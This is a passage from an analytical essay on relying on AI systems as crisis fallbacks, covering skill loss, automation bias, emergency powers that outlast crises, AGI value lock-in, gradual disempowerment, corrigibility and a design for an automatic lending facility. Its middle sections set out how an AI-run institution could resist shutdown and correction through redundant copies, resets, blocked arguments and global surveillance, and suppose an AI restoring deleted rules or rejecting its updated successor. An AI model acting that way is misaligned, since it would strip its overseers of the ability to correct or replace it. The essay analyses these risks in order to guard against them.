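van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that the journal published under the same title as the Polish study, prefer to call what happened "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths may have more attention for exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each one. They do not consider this harmful unless the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

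A skill is worth maintaining if the machine that replaces it could fail everywhere at once and people would need the skill before they had time to relearn it. Few people can still do long division quickly, but this hardly matters because calculators do not all fail at once. Staff who settle trades probably do not need to remember how to do all of it on paper. But somebody at a central bank needs to be able to judge whether a bank is insolvent, because a bank run leaves no time to learn.

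### Missing the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested it on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive advice with mistakes planted in three of the six cases. Despite their training, these doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Every doctor received AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

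People with more skill catch more of a machine's mistakes, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. If long use of AI also weakens skill, it will make automation bias more dangerous, because people will be less able to check the AI's advice against their own knowledge.

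Even without following bad advice, a person supervising a machine can also lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The jet hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had to work out what was wrong in seconds, with unreliable speed readings, after the autopilot had been flying for hours.

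People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors needed to be able to tell when GPT-4 was right, which takes knowledge of the subject and of where the AI tends to fail. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI would not have improved their results.

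### When institutions stop checking

People often miss mistakes, so societies also rely on institutions to correct errors. Courts hear appeals, auditors check accounts, journalists investigate and rival experts try to prove each other wrong. This works well only if they can get evidence independently of the organisation they are checking.

In Britain's Post Office scandal, people were convicted because they could not effectively challenge a computer system's errors. From 1999 to 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting, based on data from an accounting system called Horizon. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants could not get the records that might have provided that evidence. The Post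 Office, which depended on Horizon, brought most of the prosecutions itself.

The correction came from outside the Post Office. *Computer Weekly* published the first stories about the Horizon software in 2009, independent accountants found problems, and 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In 2019 a judge ruled that bugs could have caused the missing sums, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of remaining convictions. Horizon was ordinary software, and experts could eventually examine its code and error logs to find out what went wrong. Tracing a mistake by a trained model would be much harder, particularly if the model had changed since.

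In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) worry that AI will make mistakes and also weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. They use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. This gap can grow in ordinary use because serious failures may be too rare to bring people's trust back down. An organisation can then have an official human reviewer who has neither the time nor the evidence to disagree with the system. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but the Post Office case fits its argument well.

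Common-cause failure applies to checkers too. Suppose an auditor, a court, a journalist and a rival expert each have a 50% chance of spotting a mistake. If they work independently, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all use the same AI model to review the evidence, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that all four miss the mistake could be close to 50%, even if none of them has become lazier or less skilled. In a crisis, they would also be under pressure to approve the fallback AI's decisions quickly, and might have only its own records to check those decisions against.

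AI can strengthen error correction when its mistakes differ from people's. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two radiologists reading each scan. The AI-supported radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The number of cancers that came to light between screenings was no higher, so the AI had not led radiologists to miss more cancers of other kinds. An auditor could similarly use AI to search a fallback system's records for payments that make no sense, preferably with a different model from the one that made the payments.

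## Can people take control back after the crisis?

Finding an AI fallback's mistakes is useful only if people can correct them, which may mean taking the work back from the AI. Societies faced this problem long before computers, because people given emergency powers also have to give them back.

### The Roman dictatorship

In the early Roman Republic, a dictator was a temporary official. One of the two consuls, who normally led the government, named a dictator to deal with a particular problem, such as a war or an election that the consuls could not hold. By custom, dictators resigned once they had finished the task, and most did so quickly. Many histories also say the job lasted six months at most, but the surviving accounts contradict this, and the custom probably mattered more.

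The consuls stayed in office under the dictator, so someone was always ready to take over again. The Senate kept control of public money, and a dictator appointed to hold an election could not take command of an army against the Senate's wishes.

The Romans went more than a century without a dictator after the war with Hannibal ended in 201 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war and used it to rewrite Rome's laws. His term had no fixed end, but he gave up the office by 79 BC. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, and in 46 BC he received the office for ten years. Early in 44 BC he became dictator for life. Senators killed him within weeks, and Rome abolished the office.

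Rome had relied mainly on custom to make dictators resign. By Sulla's time, nobody alive had seen a dictator do so, and both Sulla and Caesar could use their armies to overrule the Senate.

### Emergencies that outlast the crisis

Under American law, a national emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can also end it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

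But publishing a notice is easy. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows at least ten emergencies from 2001 or earlier still in force in June 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981. Another emergency about Iran, declared in 1980, seems to have been forgotten. The government lifted its restrictions in 1981 but left the emergency in place, and the list has no record of anyone renewing or ending it.

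The emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is in its 25th consecutive year of renewal, Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Emergencies can also continue when the problem is easing. In December 2026 the White House extended one over drug trafficking for another year, although overdose deaths had fallen by 14%, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026).

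Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on particular governments or groups. They do not put the United States under emergency rule, and some of the sanctions may still be justified. But they show that a deadline is a weak limit if the person who holds the power can extend it alone. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency at the Mexican border in place.

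That emergency also broke with custom. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts only five earlier declarations under the same law that did not involve economic sanctions powers. All five responded to sudden events, such as Hurricane Katrina, but there was no sudden crisis at the border in 2019. As in Rome, people had mostly followed the custom for a long time, but nothing forced the next person to follow it.

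Some states of emergency end. Congress voted to end the US national emergency over Covid-19, and Joe Biden signed the resolution in April 2023. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, two years after the terrorist attacks in Paris, but only after parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. An AI fallback could become permanent in the same way if officials declared the crisis over and then gave the system the same work under a normal contract.

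### Why nobody presses the off switch

An official may have full legal authority to switch off an AI system and still be unable to do it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people can shut down an AI system safely only if they spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without causing something worse.

The longer an AI fallback runs, the harder it is for people to take back control. Other services connect to it and stop working when it does. The people who used to do the job retire or move elsewhere, and those who stay lose practice. Switching the system off then causes immediate, visible harm, and whoever does it gets the blame. The harm from leaving it on may be larger, but it is spread over many years and many people, most of whom don't know what caused it.

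In 2025, Britain's Post Office was still using a version of its Horizon accounting software, six years after losing in court over it. Few computer systems have had a worse reputation, but thousands of branches could not open without it, and its replacement was late and over budget. Horizon was never a fallback, and later versions were more reliable than the early ones. Still, a scandal on that scale did not get it switched off, so a fallback with a few unexplained errors is likely to stay on.

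The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose an AI system takes over a country's welfare payments in a crisis and keeps the job afterwards. Giving the work back to people would cost $20 million at first, including the harm from late payments during the change. This cost grows by 30% a year as staff leave and more offices connect to the system. After *t* years, in millions of dollars, it is

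20 × 1.3ᵗ

The system also wrongly rejects some claims, which does $15 million of harm a year. Most of the people it rejects never appeal, so officials see only $3 million of that harm. If they plan ten years ahead, they think stopping the system would prevent $30 million of harm, when it would prevent $150 million.

| Years since the crisis | Cost of stopping | Worth it, as far as officials can see? | Worth it in fact? |
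|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | $26 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $34 million | No | Yes |
| 5 | $74 million | No | Yes |
| 7 | $125 million | No | Yes |
| 8 | $163 million | No | No |

For about a year and a half, the harm officials can see justifies stopping the system. For the next six years, they keep it by mistake because they can't see all the harm. After nearly eight years, even someone who knew about all the harm would keep it, at least if they were looking ten years ahead, although the country would have been far better off if officials had stopped it at the beginning.

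The two problems need different remedies. If an audit revealed half of the harm, officials would have about five years to act instead of a year and a half. If the ministry kept enough trained staff to limit growth in the cost of stopping to 10% a year, stopping would remain worthwhile for 21 years. But officials who still saw only a fifth of the harm would think it worthwhile for only about four years.

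Real officials might do worse than this. The example assumes that they will pay $20 million today to prevent $30 million of harm over ten years, but they may face an election in two years and decide not to spend the money.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

The people running the system in this example could still switch it off if they were willing to accept the consequences. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a more extreme case, in which nobody could switch the system off. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. This theoretical argument about what is feasible has three steps.

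First, AI could store values without error. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an institution could store an entire artificial mind that had discussed the founders' views with them in detail, and consult it about new cases.

Computers can protect such a mind from accidental damage by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them agree on. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart and replace any that were destroyed.

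Second, AI could carry out the stored values. Human institutions depend on people who have their own goals, while an AI system might be built to care only about the institution's goals. Its values could still change as it learned about the world, so the institution could return its AI systems to a tested state at regular intervals, have several copies make each important decision, and start up a fresh copy of the original mind to judge anything new. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

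The third step is that the institution could resist disruption. Finnveden and colleagues consider what has ended governments in the past: foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. They assume an institution with more economic and military power than everyone else combined. It would have no foreign rivals, and its AI systems would not age. A coup usually needs soldiers or officials to take part or let it happen, and this institution would not need human soldiers or officials. It could have an AI system watch every person on Earth. Even an asteroid impact that blocked out the sun for years would not destroy it if it had nuclear power and copies on several continents.

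Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid but are less certain about the second, because they cannot rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. Their caution still seems right, since the Hugging Face break-in showed that developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. But the institution would need only human-level AI, and it could take its time because it could ban faster, less careful rivals.

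### Preserving the mistakes

Much of this design, such as the separate copies and the trusted version to return to, would also help a fallback survive a disaster. But the same features can protect a bad rule as well as a good one. Digital error correction keeps a stored instruction exactly as written, even if it was a mistake from the start.

People may later try to remove a harmful rule that a fallback's designers gave it. If they miss one copy of the rule, the system may use that copy to restore the others. A newer version of the AI might learn from experience that the rule was harmful, but the original might judge that the newer version had drifted. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for preventing unwanted changes of values would also prevent changes that come from reflection and learning. They hope many institutions would want to allow those changes.

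An AI system that resisted all pressure to suspend Britain's banknote law in an emergency would have blocked the financial rescue of 1866.

### How far the argument goes

*AGI and Lock-in* does not claim that anyone will build such an institution, and it acknowledges that almost nobody may want one they could not later change. It also describes benefits of stability, such as protecting basic human rights, and suggests that an institution could resist all changes except those made in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote. An institution strong enough to prevent a revolution could still let people vote to reform it.

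The assumption of overwhelming power matters because a fallback that runs one country's payments would not meet it. Neighbouring countries, suppliers or a human army could shut it down. Finnveden and colleagues name cyberattacks as their main uncertainty about whether anyone could destroy even a dominant institution.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) agrees with much of the philosopher William MacAskill's book about the long-term future but thinks it uses "lock-in" for different things without distinguishing them. Values could stop changing because one power enforced its own, or because competition had left only the values that spread best. A rule against concentrating power might prevent the first outcome but not the second.

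Competition could also keep values changing. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his later work, asks whether natural selection might operate among several undying AI institutions with conflicting values, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. MacAskill's longer paper partly answers this by suggesting that rivals could coexist indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. But in the past, new weapons have always eventually overcome such advantages.

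### Ten years at a time

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is relevant to a temporary fallback because it argues that a permanent institution could be built in stages. If the leaders of a world government can secure their power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Power can last much longer if each term is longer than the one before. Suppose each attempt to extend power has a 90% chance of success, so ten successes in a row have a 35% chance. If every term lasts 10 years, ten terms add up to a century, and the chance of holding power for 10,000 years is practically zero. If the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, there is a 35% chance of holding power for 10,230 years.

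Caesar's dictatorships, which grew from eleven days to a lifetime, look like an early attempt to make emergency power permanent, but he died within weeks of receiving the last one. American emergencies have lasted for decades, but each renewal still extends them by only one year. MacAskill accepts that history has constantly changed, but he thinks AI could remove many causes of that change, including the deaths of rulers. He also expects people in power to have good reasons for taking the first step toward permanent power. If AI made dangerous weapons easy to build, for example, a government might need widespread surveillance to keep people safe for the next few years, and the same surveillance would help it stay in power.

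Repeated extensions seem the most plausible way for an emergency measure to become permanent, because each one could be reasonable when proposed. The weak point is the assumption that success in one term makes the next one longer. The opposite has often been true of rulers, who made enemies and mistakes. MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen, and his argument depends on AI that is much more capable and reliable than today's. His Forethought essay collection, *Better Futures*, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open, though the American record suggests that calling a commitment temporary is not enough to make it end.

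### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. A government that voters can remove also depends on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

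If AI does more of this work, governments will depend on people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to tax their citizens and so can more easily ignore them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write and explain the laws. Police and soldiers could no longer refuse to fire on a crowd if machines had replaced them. People could lose influence in this way even if every AI system did its job as instructed.

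Attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone. People then have an income, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

People who want to take a function back from AI need some way to insist on it. The Soviet soldiers who refused to join the 1991 coup and the truck owners who went on strike in Chile had power because others could not do without them. A government with a capable AI fallback could keep operating through a strike by its own officials, so they would have less power to demand their jobs back.

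Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account leaves out resistance. He says it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and shows a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and this has changed the course of earlier technologies. He expects major social conflict before AI advances very far, perhaps set off just by the expectation of what it will do, much as a rumour can start a bank run.

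He is right that nobody should treat the decline as inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken the opposition. Which side is right may depend on timing. Resistance is strongest while the economy and the army still need people, so a conflict might stop the process if it came early but fail if it came late. Conflict could also make matters worse if a frightened government responded by automating its police.

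Another possible reply is that governments do not serve people very well now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens had little influence when economic elites or organised interests disagreed with them. Other political scientists dispute this, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. If Gilens and Page are right, people have less influence to lose, but also less power to resist losing it.

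### An AI that accepts correction

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people change its goals or shut it down, even when this conflicts with its current goals. A corrigible fallback would remove one obstacle to people taking back control, because it would not try to keep its position. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, agrees with Finnveden and colleagues that digital systems could preserve values without error, and proposes corrigibility as one way to keep those values from becoming permanent.

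Formation Research suggests restarting a system regularly or building it to stop working after a certain time. A system that expires is less reliable, which is a serious fault in a fallback. Restarting can even make it harder to take control back, since *AGI and Lock-in* describes it as a way to keep values fixed. A restart gives people a chance to take over, but if nobody does, the old version carries on. Formation Research adds that both measures would fail against a system able to rewrite its own design.

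The officials in the welfare example kept their system because stopping it was expensive and they could not see most of the harm. The system never resisted anyone, so corrigibility would not have helped them. A corrigible system might still help by reporting its own errors, but only those it could detect.

A system that accepts correction also needs a way to determine whose correction to accept. During a coup, this is as hard to decide as who may activate the system. If the system chooses between rival claimants itself, the losing side will say that it has refused correction. A court could settle the question in ordinary times, but after a crisis bad enough to bring down a government, there may be two rival courts or no court at all.

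Even if the system knows whom to obey, there may be nobody competent to take over. When a Roman dictator resigned, the consuls were still in office, and when the Federal Reserve's 2023 emergency lending program closed, banks could still borrow from its discount window. But a corrigible AI that offered to hand back a country's tax system might find that the tax office no longer existed. Public employees and hospitals would go without money if it stopped anyway. If it kept running the system until somebody was ready, it could be in charge for a very long time without ever refusing an instruction.

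Human administrators have run a territory that had no government to hand power back to. In September 1999, after East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia, militias backed by the Indonesian army destroyed much of the territory. Most senior officials were Indonesian, and they left. In October, the United Nations took over the entire government, with power to make laws and run the courts, and it had to help create a new government to replace it. The East Timorese elected an assembly in August 2001, and the country became independent in May 2002. Foreign troops returned in 2006 after fighting that involved the new army and police.

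The United Nations had good reasons to leave East Timor. The mission was expensive, its staff had homes elsewhere, and local leaders were demanding power. An AI fallback that governed cheaply and reasonably well would give people much less reason to do the slow, expensive work of building its replacement.

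## What arrangements make a fallback safer to rely on?

People can make handback easier by choosing carefully, before a crisis, which work an AI system will take over. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, propose six questions for judging whether AI suits a task in regulation or crisis management:

1. Does the AI have enough data?
2. Do the rules of the task stay the same?
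3. Can people give the AI clear objectives?
4. Can the authority that uses it decide alone?
5. Can people tell who is responsible for a mistake?
6. Would a mistake be catastrophic?

Their ratings for two crisis tasks are very different.

| | Closing a small failed bank | Managing a global financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Limited | Very rare or none |
| Can the rules change? | Partly | Completely |
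| Objectives | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Who decides | Mostly one authority | Several, in different countries |
| Responsibility | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Harm from mistakes | Moderate | Very severe |

When a small bank fails, the law sets out most of the steps. Officials close the bank, work out how much of each deposit is insured, and pay the customers or move their accounts elsewhere. American regulators closed 157 banks in 2010 alone, so a model would have many past US cases to learn from. It could calculate the payouts over a weekend, and a customer who received too little could complain on Monday. Systemic financial crises, however, occur in a typical OECD country in only one year out of 43, and officials from several countries then have to agree on which banks to save and who bears the losses.

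AI has improved since 2023, so concerns about data now rule out fewer uses of it, but the conflicts over objectives and authority remain. People can settle some of these conflicts in advance, for example with a law that lets one authority lend on fixed terms. The AI then has a small, well-defined job in the crisis, though it would be unfit to manage the whole crisis.

Danielsson and Uthemann do not say how much weight each question should get. An order to launch nuclear missiles can have a clear objective and a single authority behind it, but nobody can undo it. If the answer to the last question is that a fallback's mistakes would be catastrophic, people should probably keep the decision, whatever the other answers are. Asking the AI only for advice may not achieve this. Danielsson and Uthemann see little difference between advice and a decision when officials cannot follow the AI's reasoning.

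### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Even when a task is carefully chosen for AI, people still need to be able to do it if the AI fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* therefore counts such a fallback as a control only if it has funding and staff who practise it. The paper calls the fallback "fictional" if a firm has dismantled the old manual process or let it decay.

A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service can fall back on its call centre if there are enough staff to answer every call, but managers who see few calls coming in will be tempted to cut jobs there. If another bank replaces its written rules for spotting suspicious payments with a trained model and then deletes the rules, it has no fallback, though its risk register may still list one.

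These are hypothetical examples, and the paper has no data on whether firms that follow its rule do better. Silicon Valley Bank is a real case that supports the rule. When the run began, the bank could in principle borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window. But a Federal Reserve review in April 2023 found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the window in 2022 and had not made the arrangements needed to raise cash quickly.

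An AI system can also fail without stopping. A model that scores loan applications may keep answering on time while its scores get worse because the bank has started serving a different kind of customer. Software that only checks whether the model is running will not detect this. The paper therefore recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as having failed. This limit would also help with handback, since staff could take over once the AI reached it, without first having to persuade their managers.

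### What firms have to test

*The AI Resilience Gap* explains that British rules require financial firms to identify their important services and set a limit on tolerable disruption to each. Firms must show that they could stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires firms to test their computer systems and manage the risks from their suppliers. Both sets of rules cover AI in the same way as other technology.

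A firm may be able to keep a service within its limit by switching to another AI supplier. This protects it if one supplier fails, but not if all the leading models share a flaw or staff have forgotten how to do the work. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The British Treasury can bring critical suppliers under direct supervision, but in April members of parliament criticised it for not committing to do this for the major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

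More than nine in ten banking executives say they could withstand a large AI disruption, according to KPMG (2026), but about half have tested such a scenario only once, and more than a quarter have never tested one. KPMG sells consulting services, so it has a reason to stress this gap. *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that banks have cut back the manual alternatives to their AI and that it is unclear whether their present staff could handle the volume.

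On 26 March 2026, Synthetic Users, a small software company that uses language models to play customers in research interviews, practised losing its web host and its AI supplier at the same time. According to the company's report, *Business Continuity & Technology Resiliency Exercise 2026* (Ventura, 2026), staff switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's in 38 minutes, within the two-hour target. Moving to a different web host took 3 hours and 12 minutes instead of the scheduled 90 minutes, and staff had to fix small differences between the main and standby systems by hand. The company restored full service after 3 hours and 50 minutes, ten minutes inside its overall target.

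The company's own figures suggest that changing AI suppliers can be quick if engineers have prepared for it, but the company did not test whether people could do the work without AI.

In March 2019, attackers encrypted files at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and many of its plants switched to manual work. The worst-hit division ran at about half its normal output in the first days. The systems that failed were ordinary computers, but the attack gives some idea of what losing an AI system would be like. A bank that relies on AI should plan to do less than usual if the AI fails, and decide beforehand which work can wait.

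Authorities are preparing larger exercises. The Bank of England's 2027 test of how well firms can keep operating will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). In December 2026, financial authorities were due to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. G7 finance ministers have approved exercises on AI attacks against banks (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026). Large American banks are planning how to protect accounts and keep operating after a major attack (Mills, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, 2026).

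Most of these plans concern an attacker who uses AI. A bank could also test its own reliance on AI by switching it off for a day and measuring how much work staff complete without it. Staff would get some practice, which preserved skill in the simulation where AI was unavailable 25% of the time.

### Designing an automatic lending facility

Suppose a central bank wants to lend automatically to banks that suffer a run. A fixed rule determines when the lending starts and how much the central bank lends. An AI system values the collateral and looks for fraud, two tasks that suit AI fairly well by the six criteria. The numbers in the table are only examples.

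| Part | Design | Failure it guards against | Cost in speed or credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Customers withdraw 5% of a bank's deposits within a few hours | Officials act too slowly or cannot agree | People can try to set it off on purpose |
| Independent data | Two of three separate sources confirm the withdrawals | One source is wrong or an attacker has altered it | Checking takes time, and a real run may go undetected |
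| Spending cap | 30% of the bank's deposits | Large losses on a bank that cannot repay | Depositors may rush to leave before the money runs out |
| Human review | Officials can stop new loans once the first half of the money is gone | The system lends by mistake or to an insolvent bank | Depositors may doubt that the second half will come |
| Expiry | New lending ends on the first Friday at least two business days after the trigger | Emergency lending becomes permanent | Depositors may leave before the deadline |
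| Handback | The interest rate rises every week, and staff practise running the facility by hand | Banks and officials come to depend on it | A high rate may deter banks that need help |
| Public record | The central bank publishes total lending daily and borrowers' names after two years | Officials hide mistakes or favour certain banks | Banks may avoid borrowing for fear of exposure |

The three data sources could be the central bank's payment records, the troubled bank's accounts and a private payment network. Suppose each has a 1% chance of falsely indicating a run and a 5% chance of missing a real one, and that their errors are independent.

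| Rule for starting the facility | False alarm | Missed run |
|---|---|---|
| One source reports a run | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two sources report it | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three sources report it | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Adding a second source nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed runs. A third source fixes most of that problem, but the benefit disappears if all three rely on the same supplier or AI model. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different AI from the firms they regulate and to consult several suppliers on important questions. The facility would also need computers and power separate from those of the banks it protects.

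### The facility in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, and its customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March. If they had withdrawn it steadily over ten hours, they would have reached 5% of deposits after about two hours, and the facility would then have started lending the bank enough to cover further withdrawals.

The first half of the money, about $26 billion, would have lasted roughly six hours. Officials could not have stopped this part, but they could have used those six hours to work out what was happening and decide about the rest. That decision would have been hard because the bank had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on its bonds and about $16 billion of capital, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it was sound. An AI system could have updated these figures within minutes, but the decision to risk more public money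 would still have been political.

By the end of the day, the facility would have lent about $33 billion of a possible $52 billion. The bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. If the promise of support had not calmed them overnight, the money would have run out soon after the bank opened, so officials would have needed another plan by then, such as a wider guarantee or an orderly closure. A higher cap would have given officials more time, but it would have put more public money into a bank that might not have been able to repay it.

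New lending would have started on Thursday 9 March and ended on Friday 17 March. A Friday deadline lets officials arrange what comes next while banks are closed. The loans should last several months, because a bank that had to repay everything that Friday evening could face a new run. Only the legislature should be able to extend the deadline, since American presidents have renewed their own emergency powers for decades.

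New lending would still stop on the Friday if nobody in authority could be reached. Existing loans and ordinary payments would continue, because stopping new lending should not shut down the whole payment system. Borrowers would then return to the discount window or private lenders. The facility's interest rate would have to stay high enough to prevent the borrowing for profit that the 2023 program seems to have allowed.

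Publishing borrowers' names immediately could start a run. In September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches the next day. But outsiders can't catch a central bank's mistakes if they can't see its loans. Auditors should therefore get immediate access to every loan and to the data behind the trigger.

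If the facility refuses to lend to a bank, the bank should also be able to challenge the decision. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that courts can ask a human supervisor to explain a decision, while an AI system may be unable to give a reason that anyone understands. This is another argument for basing lending decisions on a written rule. A refusal that resulted from the AI's valuation of the collateral would be harder to explain, so the bank should be able to have a person check the valuation.

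### A promise that officials can cancel

Officials want to be able to cancel a mistaken loan, but a promise to lend does less to deter a run if they can easily cancel it. The power to cancel can weaken the promise even if officials never use it, because depositors have to decide whether to withdraw their money before they know what officials will do.

The bank run model can give a rough idea of the loss. In the example with only AI investors, a fully credible promise lowered the crisis threshold from 0.50 to 0.33. The next table shows the threshold when investors think officials might cancel the promise.

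| Chance of cancellation that investors expect | Officials can cancel all the support | The first half is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.43 |

If investors think there is a 50% chance of cancellation, guaranteeing half of the support recovers nearly half of the lost benefit. But officials then cannot stop the first loans, even if they realise within minutes that the system has made a mistake. In the Silicon Valley Bank example, if the collateral for the first $26 billion turned out to be worth 10% less than the loans and the bank could not repay, the central bank would lose $2.6 billion.

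Officials could reduce the conflict by promising to cancel a rescue only if the data were false or the borrower had committed fraud. Depositors in a real run would then have less reason to fear a cancellation. But officials under political pressure might describe an unpopular rescue as a fraud case, and depositors would be unlikely to believe the promise again. Requiring a second institution to agree would make this misuse harder, though it would also slow the response to real fraud.

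How much to guarantee should depend on how easily people can repair a mistake. A central bank can recover most of a bad loan if it holds good collateral, so guaranteeing half seems reasonable. If a fallback could order the use of force, people should be able to cancel all of its actions, even if that makes its threats or promises less convincing.

### Strengthening human institutions instead

A country could also spend the money on making its institutions better at handling crises. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, examine three past crises for Chatham House, a British policy institute, to find out when a crisis leads governments to create lasting rules and institutions. They do not compare human institutions with AI fallbacks, but their cases help show which problems a fallback could have solved.

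In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments responded largely through existing central banks, finance ministries and international forums. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response succeeded because the major economies all suffered, these institutions were in place, experts understood how the trouble was spreading, and a few authorities had enough power to act quickly. They acknowledge that people still dispute how successful it was, and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

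In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services, and cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack. A fallback would have helped the hospitals, but installing the fix on time would have prevented much of the damage, probably for less money than a second set of systems.

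The response to the Covid-19 pandemic was a failure of authority and trust. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow a common plan. Countries competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus had come from and which experts to believe. An AI system might have produced better forecasts or a fairer plan for sharing vaccines, but it could not have made governments accept them either.

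Three cases are too few to establish which conditions matter, especially since the researchers drew the conditions from those same cases. They also measured success by whether lasting reform followed, not by whether people handled the emergency well. But the speed of the Federal Reserve's response in 2023 fits the idea that existing institutions are important.

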